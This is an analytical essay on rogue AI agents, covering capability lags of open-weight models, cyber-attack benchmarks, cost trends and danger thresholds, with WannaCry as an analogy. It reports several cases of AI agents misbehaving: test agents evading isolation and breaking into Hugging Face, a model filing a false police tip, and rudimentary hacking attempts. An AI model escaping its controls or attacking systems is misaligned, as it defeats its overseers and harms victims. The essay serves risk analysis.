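# Rogue AI agents that are weaker than their defenders but still dangerous

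## Being weaker than defenders and being unable to do harm

A rogue AI agent is one that keeps acting without the authorisation of any person or organisation responsible for it. People who worry about such agents often ask whether the defenders will have better AI than the agents do. That is a different question from whether a given agent can do serious harm, and an episode from 2017, before today's kind of AI agents existed, illustrates the difference.

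On 12 May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware began spreading around the world, locking the files on computers and demanding money to release them. It was also a worm, so it copied itself from one machine to another without human direction. It had no intelligence in any sense that matters here. *Investigation* (2017), a report by Britain's National Audit Office, found that it affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. England's National Health Service (NHS) was not its specific target, but the worm locked staff out of their devices at 34 of the country's 236 NHS trusts, the local bodies that run hospitals and other services. Another 46 trusts were not infected but still reported disruption, in some cases because they had switched off their own systems as a precaution. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and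 estimated the true number at about 19,494. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled, and five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere.

The defenders were far more capable than the WannaCry worm. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, about two months before the attack, and NHS Digital, the body that ran the health service's national IT, had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to apply it. Most of the infected NHS devices ran a version of Windows that the patch covered. Even an organisation that had not patched could have kept the worm out by managing its internet-facing firewalls. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security practice could have prevented. The failure was in getting the available fixes applied. NHS Digital had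 inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it had no power to make a trust fix anything, and the Department of Health had no formal way to find out which trusts had acted on the alerts.

The damage could have been worse, but on the evening of the first day a security researcher activated a kill-switch in WannaCry that stopped it from locking more devices. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients and no stolen data, none of them paid the ransom, and NHS England closed the incident after a week. WannaCry is also poor evidence about AI, since people wrote it and it could not adapt. It shows only that an attacker much weaker than its defenders can still stop hospitals from working normally.

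### Terms

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an AI agent as a system that can carry out complex tasks adaptively, use tools and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. The word "rogue" describes an agent's status and implies nothing about its motives. An agent might become rogue by leaving the environment its developer set up for it, or because someone started it and then abandoned it.

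Several related terms have slightly different meanings. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously "without human knowledge or permission". An agent that its developer knows about but cannot stop would still be rogue in the sense used here. "Loss of control" is a stronger condition, which Bengio and colleagues define as regaining control being extremely costly or impossible, whereas many rogue agents might be easy to switch off once someone notices them. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, both of which have happened, from full escape and infiltrating an organisation from inside, which he regards as still hypothetical.

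The press uses "rogue" more loosely. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that recruits other AI agents for a cryptomining operation, which uses computing power to earn cryptocurrency. If criminals directed the agent, it has a sponsor and falls outside the definition. The damage to its victims would be the same either way, so attacks that people direct are still useful evidence about what a rogue agent could do.

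A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date. Defenders are everyone who tries to prevent, detect, stop or repair the harm a rogue agent does. This definition is deliberately broad. In 2017 it covered both Microsoft and a doctor's practice with a few desktop computers and no staff who understood why software needs patches.

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set by training that determine the model's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues stress that release is irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy, but people who have downloaded the model keep theirs. Users can also strip out safeguards far more easily than they can with a model that stays on its developer's servers. A rogue agent running on an open-weight model does not need continued access to anything the model's developer controls.

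The capability lead is how much more capable the defenders' best systems are than the rogue agent at the same date. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and cyber security, gives an example. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. ExploitBench is a Carnegie Mellon test of whether a model can turn 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software into working attacks. The most severe outcome on the test is running any code the attacker likes on the target. Kimi K3 achieved that on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models averaged about twenty.

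That is a large lead on one kind of task. Kimi K3 may still be able to do harm, because many targets are much easier to attack than the ones on the test. The lead can also be measured in time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models lag the best closed models by less than a year on prominent benchmarks.

### Two separate questions

The danger threshold for a particular serious harm is the level of capability above which an agent can do that harm, at a given cost and against the protections in place. An agent can be above or below this threshold, and weaker or stronger than the defenders' best systems, which gives four combinations.

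| | Below the level needed for serious harm | Above the level needed for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Weaker than the defenders' best systems** | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends a false tip to a police website, July 2026; the site marks it as spam | WannaCry disrupts at least 80 NHS trusts, May 2017 |
| **As strong as the defenders' best systems, or stronger** | Agents inside four AI companies, February to March 2026: able to start small rogue deployments, unable to make them highly robust | No clear case so far; Dario Amodei's forecast of a swarm of agents that takes over the internet |

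The examples are imperfect, and not all of them involve rogue agents in the strict sense. The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes the police case. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Nobody forwarded the tip to the police.

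The same timeline includes a case that is harder to classify. Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI, found that agents had made "apparently failed rudimentary hacking attempts" on Library and Archives Canada in May and June 2026. Their apparent failure suggests that the case belongs in the left-hand column, at least for that target. Transluce could not confidently link the attempts to a particular developer, so the correct row is unknown.

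The lower left cell draws on METR's assessment of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Defenders probably had nothing much better at the time. METR judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust against security measures and monitoring. This judgement covers only one month and one kind of harm, lasting operation against resistance. METR expected the answer to change substantially within months.

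In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing did considerably more. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that they got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased OpenAI prototype drove most of the activity. The agents ran code on dozens of servers and exposed some private data, but OpenAI said that customer data and the service itself were unaffected. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). That is a forecast from someone arguing for slower development, so it belongs in the lower right cell only as a possibility.

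An agent can be weaker than its defenders and still be able to do harm. Let *a* be the agent's capability, *d* the capability of the defenders' best system, and *T* the capability needed to do the harm. The agent is weaker than the defenders if *a* < *d*, and unable to do the harm if *a* < *T*. The first inequality implies the second only if *T* is at least as high as *d*. In May 2017, *d* was very high, but *T* for disrupting English hospitals was very low because many trusts had not installed the patch. WannaCry's capability was between the two, so it could disrupt hospitals despite being weaker than the defenders' best system.

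Single numbers oversimplify capabilities. Bengio and colleagues describe present AI capabilities as "jagged", with systems that excel at some hard tasks and fail at easier ones, so the comparison has to be made separately for each kind of harm. But the symbols do clarify how a lead could prevent harm. A better system in a laboratory does not change *T*. It prevents harm only if defenders use it to raise *T*, for instance by finding and closing weaknesses, or to catch and undo attacks already under way.

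### The argument that a lead is enough

Somebody who thinks that a lasting lead would protect people from rogue agents therefore needs an account of how it does so. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Rogue agents stay behind the best systems that defenders control.
2. Defenders put those systems to work where attacks land, and they do so in time.
3. A better system in defence beats a worse one in attack.
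4. People can tolerate or repair whatever gets through.

If all four premises are true, a lasting lead is enough. Only premise 1 concerns who is ahead. Premise 2 concerns distribution, and "where attacks land" includes the doctor's practice as well as the AI company. Premise 3 concerns attacks that come when the better system is already in place. It is about the offence-defence balance, meaning how much attackers and defenders must each spend to prevail. Premise 4 is needed because no defence stops everything, and how hard it is to satisfy depends heavily on the kind of harm. A health service can work through a backlog of cancelled appointments, but nobody can reverse the deaths from an epidemic.

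The argument needs all four premises, so moderate doubts about each add up. Someone who is 90 per cent confident in each one, taking the earlier ones as given, should be about 66 per cent confident that all four are true (0.9⁴). A false premise would remove this reason for expecting safety, but it would not show that rogue agents will do serious harm. They might all stay below the threshold for reasons unrelated to anyone's lead, or there might be very few of them.

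### An early proposal and its authors' doubts

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argued that as training becomes cheaper, dangerous capabilities reach more people, but the companies that spend most on computing power gain from the same improvements and so tend to stay ahead. They proposed that these companies could use their leading models to defend against weaker ones. Their main example is cyber security, where tools running on advanced models could find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. They also mention automatic detection of disinformation. Most of the paper is about people who misuse models, with a shorter passage on models that pursue goals of their own.

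They did not claim that this would be sufficient, and they had doubts about most of the argument. The lead might shrink, because in some fields performance has a ceiling and others catch up once the leaders approach it. The lead is also much larger over an individual with a small budget than over a state or a careless company that can train models close to the frontier. Their partial answer is that leaders with more computing power can run many more copies of a model in defence, even when each copy is hardly better than the attacker's.

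Deploying defences raises other problems. Pilz and colleagues thought companies might not build defensive tools without government contracts. A system that protects a sensitive network may need direct access to it and permission to act in real time without a human checking, "which brings new risks". Protecting people from AI-driven manipulation could mean monitoring their private messages.

Their most serious doubt is whether the better system wins at all. Some technologies may favour attack so strongly that superior models do not help much. They single out biotechnology, where a very capable model for predicting protein structures might still fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. They advise governments to prepare ways of restricting the spread of such capabilities, since defending afterwards might not be feasible.

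The word "control" in premise 1 raises a further difficulty. Pilz and colleagues point out that defenders may not be able to rely on the most advanced models if those models are themselves hard to control. A responsible developer could decline to deploy such a model, but as costs fell, more people would be able to build one, and eventually somebody less careful might deploy it. Pilz and colleagues therefore emphasise the "critical period", the time between the first discovery of a dangerous capability and the point when malicious or irresponsible actors gain access to it. They wanted developers to avoid shortening this period, above all by not publishing the parameters of advanced models, and governments to use it to prepare.

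## How far ahead the frontier is and how fast its abilities become cheap

Premise 1 was that rogue agents stay behind the best systems that defenders control. An agent that has left its developer's servers must run on an open-weight model, a stolen model, or a closed model that it buys access to until the provider notices and cuts it off. For agents outside the AI companies, the gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far behind they would be.

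It is a poor stand-in for an agent that starts inside an AI company and runs on the company's newest model. An unreleased OpenAI prototype drove most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and there is no reason to think the defenders had anything much better. Premise 1 is doubtful for such agents as long as they keep access to the model.

### Why a lasting lead and spreading danger go together

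Pilz and colleagues derive their expectation that leaders stay ahead from a simple account of how money turns into performance. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. The price of hardware determines how many operations that buys, *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). The quality of the algorithms determines how well an AI model trained with that many operations performs, *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Putting the two together gives performance as a function of investment:

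*p* = *f*(*i*) = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how accurately an AI model predicts the next word of a text. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as writing working software. Pilz and colleagues treat performance as rising smoothly, whereas a capability may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

The same investment in training buys better performance over time, because chips and algorithms both improve. The computing power that a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubled about every two years, and between 2012 and 2022 better algorithms halved the computing needed for a fixed level of image recognition every nine months. Training a system to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

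This improvement makes any given level of performance cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also increases the performance that any given budget buys, which they call the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect is the horizontal distance between the old curve and the new one, and the performance effect is the vertical distance.

To show the consequences, they imagine three kinds of actor and an unspecified "Capability X" that appears above a certain level of performance. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as big companies that build AI into their products, spend a moderate amount. Individuals and academic groups spend little. At the start, nobody can train a model with Capability X. Large investors can do so after one round of improvement, secondary actors after two,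 and an individual after three. By then the large investors have moved well beyond Capability X.

The same reasoning applies to any two budgets. At any given time, the larger budget buys more performance, so the leader stays ahead. But the smaller budget also buys more each year, so if that improvement continues, the follower eventually reaches any fixed level of performance, including the danger threshold, even if it never gains on the leader.

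The basic version assumes that investment stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms and chips, and that each actor can use only the AI models it trains itself. Relaxing the first two assumptions mostly helps the leaders. Investment by AI companies rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and OpenAI's training costs rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported figure of about $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Leading companies have also become more secretive about their methods. Both trends widen the gap, although Pilz and colleagues think that spending can grow exponentially for only a limited time.

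Relaxing the third simplification helps the followers much more. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model gets the result of a large training run without paying for it. In the example above, the individual would only need to wait for one capable developer to publish its model's weights, rather than for the third round of improvement. The individual would then be as far behind the frontier as the best developer who publishes. Theft has the same effect for whoever obtains the weights.

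Followers may also catch up faster through distillation, which is training an AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. This does not require access to the stronger model's parameters. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling from Anthropic, and suggests that Kimi K3's uneven results support such allegations. Those results are weak evidence, since a model could be uneven for other reasons. If the allegation is right, followers' speed depends partly on leaders selling access to their best systems, and leaders might lengthen the lag by keeping those systems private.

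### A worked example

Suppose frontier capability doubles every four months on some scale, followers trail by four months, and a particular harm requires eight units of capability.

| Month | Frontier systems | Followers | Who can do the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Nobody |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Nobody |
| 8 | 4 | 2 | Nobody |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | Frontier systems only |
| 16 | 16 | 8 | Both |
| 20 | 32 | 16 | Both |
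| 24 | 64 | 32 | Both |

The frontier is twice as capable as the followers in every row, and the absolute gap grows from half a unit to 32 units. Yet from month 16 the followers can do the harm. Someone who looked only at the lead would miss this, because by that measure defenders are doing at least as well in month 24 as in month 0. In the notation used earlier, *a* < *d* always holds, but *a* < *T* stops holding in month 16, after four months of warning.

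That warning period is the defenders' window, and it is the rogue-agent counterpart of the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe. If capability doubles every *D* months and followers trail by *L* months, the frontier is 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the followers, but the window is *L* months regardless of *D*. Faster progress can therefore increase the frontier's lead in capability without giving defenders more time. If the doubling time in the example fell to two months and the lag stayed at four, the frontier would be four times as capable, and the window would still be four months.

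A widening lag helps only by delaying followers, who still cross every threshold. Suppose that followers double every five months instead of four. They then reach eight units in month 20, eight months after the frontier, and 64 units in month 35, eleven months after it. They would stay below a threshold permanently only if their progress stopped, perhaps because developers no longer published stronger open-weight models, or if defenders raised *T* at least as fast as the followers improved.

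The four-month doubling time is an assumption, and estimates vary. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers AI models up to October 2025, gives an upper bound of roughly eight months for the doubling time of the length of cyber tasks that models can complete. With an eight-month doubling time and a four-month lag, the frontier would be only about 1.4 times as capable as the followers.

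On tests of fixed difficulty, models behind the frontier do start to succeed some time after frontier models. According to *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, every publicly evaluated AI model scored zero on a long cyber test called CyScenarioBench at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving parts of it in early 2026, and Kimi K3 had done so by the summer. Irregular adds that the best closed models are still clearly better at keeping a long operation going.

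### How large the lag is

The most careful measurement of the frontier's lead in a dangerous ability is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models to find how old a closed model had to be for an open one to match it.

One part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from those for people with a technical background but little security experience to those that typically need ten years of it. Each AI model had five attempts per task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and providers charge by them. GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, performed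 about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the other part, AI models had to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks without help. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test.

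AISI's headline lag of four to seven months is for the best open-weight model on each kind of test. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the institute had found a lag of six to ten months.

AISI acknowledges limits to the comparison. It had few simulated networks and regards their results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. When a model stalls, the result does not show whether it lacked security skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI did not tune its setup to the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so every score is higher than it would be in a well-defended network, though this need not change which models match each other.

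Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on the index, since January. Its earlier estimate was an average of three months, or about seven points.

The conversion from points to months is approximate. Eight points also separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Scores for individual models are uncertain as well. The open-weight model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3 that includes GPT-5.5's central estimate of 158.2. An average over several releases is more reliable than a comparison of any two models.

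Later measurements fall in the same range. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, also gives a lag of about seven months on a September test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

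The most recent estimate of the lag is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds when a public closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index built for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best open-weight model from an American company, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

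| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
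| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | About 3 months |

Open-weight models appear to be further behind on cyber tasks than in general. Raschka estimated that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, but when the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it jointly with AISI (CAISI, 2026), it fell well short of the leading closed models on offensive tasks. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven.

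A stable lag of three to seven months fits the estimates in the table about as well as a shrinking one does. AISI describes the gap as narrower than in 2025, but the evidence for that is thin. The cyber estimates were six to ten months, then four to seven, then six to seven, and the last of them uses a different method. The general estimates have stayed at three or four months.

### Why the true window could differ

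The measured lag between closed and open-weight models can come out too long or too short. The usual approach dates the frontier by the first closed model to reach a given score. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares when open and closed models reached the same scores on many tests, points out that the first model to reach a score is often one that got lucky, an example of the winner's curse. Because testers usually run more closed models than open ones, the date for closed models may come out too early and the lag too long. But developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. If developers of open-weight models do this more, their models' scores overstate what the models can do elsewhere, and the lag comes out too short.

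Raschka notes that his dates are for public releases, and that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the AI companies' own lead is longer than 93 days, perhaps by months. For a hospital, the relevant date is still when it, or a firm working for it, can use the system.

The lag also grows between releases. It was 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro became public on 4 November, and it had reached 93 days by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured at release is therefore close to a minimum, while a lag measured on an arbitrary date depends on how recently a strong open-weight model came out.

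The most serious difficulty for defenders, though, is that all these measurements show how long ago the frontier was where open-weight models are now, while defenders want to know how long open-weight models will take to reach today's frontier. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of o1-preview, a closed model from September 2024, whose performance DeepSeek R1 matched 4.3 months later. It is unclear whether that should count as the lag in September 2024 or the lag when DeepSeek caught up, and the difference matters if the lag changes over time.

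In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen since it began testing. Two months later, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February. AISI warns that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps. In July 2026, a defender could have known that open-weight models took four months to match the February frontier, but not how long they would take to match the April one, which might have been four months or ten. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, which is consistent with either.

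Open-weight models are behind in all of these comparisons, so premise 1 looks right for agents that have to run on them. But the lag is short, and it applies to the best open-weight models, which need a lot of hardware. A rogue agent confined to a single consumer graphics card would be further behind, but perhaps not by much. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for such cards match the frontier within a year or less.

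### What it costs to complete a task

For an agent with limited money, price matters as well as ability. In AISI's tests, open-weight models cost less than closed models that had come out four or five months earlier and were about equally capable on this kind of task. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

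These costs use the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so actual computing costs may differ. Some of the saving probably comes from lower profit margins rather than less computing, because anyone can host an open-weight model and competition keeps its price close to the cost of running it. A bigger limitation is that the comparison includes only tasks that both models always solved. On harder tasks, a cheap AI model may fail many times before it succeeds, or never succeed.

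Price per token and price per completed task are different quantities. If an agent can recognise a failure and try again, the expected cost of a completed task is roughly

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ chance of success

OpenAI lists the same three factors at the level of the AI model, in an article that makes the commercial case for paying for more capable systems. A tenfold fall in the price of a token only halves the cost of a task if the newer model uses five times as many tokens. Many recent models use more tokens because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A model that costs less per attempt can also cost more per completed task if it usually fails. If one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in 50, and another costs $20 and succeeds four times in five, a completed task costs $50 on average with the first and $25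 with the second.

AISI's figures show that DeepSeek V4-Pro's cost advantage over Opus 4.5 was smaller per solved task than per token. A 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a ratio of about 71. The ratio was about 45 on the narrow tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek V4-Pro may have needed more tokens per task, but the two kinds of test may also have used different mixes of input and output tokens, which providers price differently.

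When only a strong AI model can cross a threshold, the chance of success has the largest effect in the formula. DeepSeek V4-Pro's low price does not help an agent finish The Last Ones if the model cannot get through the middle of it. Low prices matter most for harms that require using modest ability repeatedly, such as trying the same well-known weakness against thousands of organisations.

### How fast a fixed ability becomes cheaper

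Estimates of how fast AI abilities become cheap differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 per cent since 2023, while spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributed this to Jevons paradox, in which people use much more of a resource when it becomes cheaper to use. But total spending does not show how much one task costs, because companies may be buying more tasks or each task may be taking more tokens.

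In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group estimated how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. They calculated the cost of running each AI model on a test by multiplying its posted price, collected between April 2024 and November 2025, by the number of tokens it used. They then compared costs at equal scores on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Among models that were the cheapest available for their score, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. The estimate for software repair is less certain because they had much less data for it.

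Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI had previously estimated that token prices for a fixed level of performance might be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 each year. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons for their lower figure. They counted the tokens each test used, so long reasoning raised a model's measured cost. They also left out 2023, when prices may have fallen unusually fast, and had almost ten times as many AI models per test. The first reason matters most here because a rogue agent has to pay for all the tokens it uses to finish a task.

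The rate of decline also varied widely around the average. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. If other abilities follow this pattern, the cost of a new one falls very quickly at first and then more slowly. That would be bad for defenders, since the fastest fall would come during the few months when they are trying to prepare. This is a guess, because the study compared different levels of performance over the same period and did not follow one ability from its first appearance.

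Prices that fall fivefold to tenfold a year would fall about 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold over a four-month lag. GLM-5.2 is 2.5 times cheaper than Opus 4.6, which is close to that range. DeepSeek V4-Pro is 45 times cheaper than a model five months older, a far larger gap, which suggests that a buyer who compares models can do much better than the trend.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the most capable AI models rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, as developers made them larger and had them reason for longer. About half of the measured progress on the science questions came with higher spending per question. So a lead at the frontier may be much smaller, or absent, for someone with a modest budget. In November 2025, most of the best models at low and medium cost were open-weight, while closed models were mostly ahead at high cost. A small organisation and a rogue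 agent with the same few dollars to spend per task would often have chosen the same model.

The recent result that casts the most doubt on falling prices is in *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which applies a method economists use to separate changes in price from changes in quality. The study multiplies each AI model's posted price by the output tokens the model used on a fixed set of tests. It estimates that from April 2025 the quality-adjusted price of a completed task rose by about a third a year (0.31 on a logarithmic scale). The interval runs from a fall of almost half to a more than fourfold rise, so the price may have risen or fallen. The main weakness is that all the token counts date from July or August 2026 but are applied to every earlier month, so the calculation misses any change in how many tokens a given model uses.

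The fivefold annual fall that Gundlach and colleagues found lies outside even that wide interval. The periods overlap for only some months, but the selection of AI models probably matters more. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimate covers only the models that offered the best price for their score. When they included all models, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two. That broader estimate is closer to what a typical customer pays, but the main estimate better fits an agent on a limited budget, which can use the cheapest model that works from any supplier.

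Frontier runs are getting more expensive, but so far AI models still complete long tasks for less than a human worker would cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of using AI models with what people would charge for the same tasks. The AI cost stayed well below the human cost even at the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, and including failed attempts did not change this. Among successful tasks, the ratio of AI cost to human cost did not rise with task length.

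Costs can fall quickly at the frontier itself. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a December AISI test on a simulated company network with much stronger protection than The Last Ones. The test had no human defenders, and the models' safeguards were off. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, at a median cost of $429 and in 42.6 hours. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded every time, for $168 and in 15.4 hours. If open-weight models keep to the lag that AISI measured in July, one of them will manage the same attack four to seven months after GPT-6 Astra first could. AISI's warning about the April jumps applies to this forecast too.

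## What makes a level of capability dangerous in itself

Lags and prices indicate when an ability will reach rogue agents, but not which abilities defenders should fear. That depends on the danger threshold *T*, the capability an agent needs to do a serious harm. A usable threshold has to specify four things:

- the harm *H*, such as stopping 30 hospitals from treating patients for a day
- the success rate *p*, which is the chance that the agent brings the harm about
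- the budget *c* that the agent can spend on trying
- the protections *W* that the targets, and everyone who defends them, have in place

*T*(*H*, *p*, *c*, *W*) is the lowest capability at which an agent that spends at most *c* has a probability of at least *p* of doing *H* against *W*.

The capability of the defenders' best system, *d*, does not appear in this definition, which is why a better system in a laboratory does not change *T*. In that sense a danger threshold is absolute. But protections and prices change all the time, and the threshold moves with them. It rises when organisations install patches, and falls when a hospital connects an old machine to the internet. It also falls as attempts get cheaper, because the same budget buys more of them. If one attempt costs *k*, the agent can afford *c*/*k* attempts, and the success rate *q* that it needs on each is

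*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*/*c*)

To have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once on a $1,000 budget, the agent needs a success rate of about 6.7 per cent if each attempt costs $100, but only about 0.7 per cent if each costs $10. A tenfold fall in price, the upper end of the yearly range that Gundlach and colleagues found, therefore lets an agent about ten times less reliable do the same harm.

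Choosing *p* and *c* requires a judgement about how bad the harm would be. Most people would find a 1 per cent chance of an epidemic intolerable but would hardly mind the same chance of a website outage.

### Two hard cases

Suppose an agent succeeds at some kind of theft once in a hundred tries, at a dollar a try. It has a 50 per cent chance of at least one success after 69 tries, 63 per cent after 100 and 95 per cent after 299, though it would look harmless if judged on one try. If each theft costs the victim $10,000, the agent does $10,000 of damage on average for every $100 it spends. Its 1 per cent success rate is just above the level needed for a 95 per cent chance of at least one theft on a budget of $300.

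This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that failure has no consequences. An agent that fails because it lacks a necessary skill will fail all hundred times. Defenders may also notice its attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of getting the agent shut down, and the agent keeps trying until one of these happens. It then succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 5), or about 17 per cent, however much money it has. Halving its success rate or doubling the chance of catching it would reduce this to about 9 per cent.

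Tests can easily miss a weak but dangerous agent. AISI gave each model ten runs on its simulated networks. An agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries would fail all ten runs about 90 per cent of the time, so a score of zero out of ten does not show that an agent is below the dangerous level of capability.

The other hard case is an agent that can harm only unpatched systems, as WannaCry mostly did. Whether it is above the threshold depends on how many such systems there are. Suppose 60 of 100 hospitals have installed a patch and 40 have not. The agent cannot disrupt a patched hospital, but it can disrupt 30 hospitals. In general, the threshold for disrupting *n* targets is the capability needed to disrupt the *n*th easiest one. If 15 of the unpatched hospitals install the patch, only 25 easy targets remain, and the threshold for disrupting 30 rises sharply. If the 60 already patched hospitals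 buy better defences instead, that threshold doesn't change.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic build their thresholds

AI companies set capability thresholds mainly to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which OpenAI (2026) still described as the foundation of its approach in May 2026, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that the same kind of actor could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.

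Three kinds of capability currently qualify: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. A model is at the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model is at the Critical level if it opens a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during its development. The 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting development until it has specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level, which it had not yet done.

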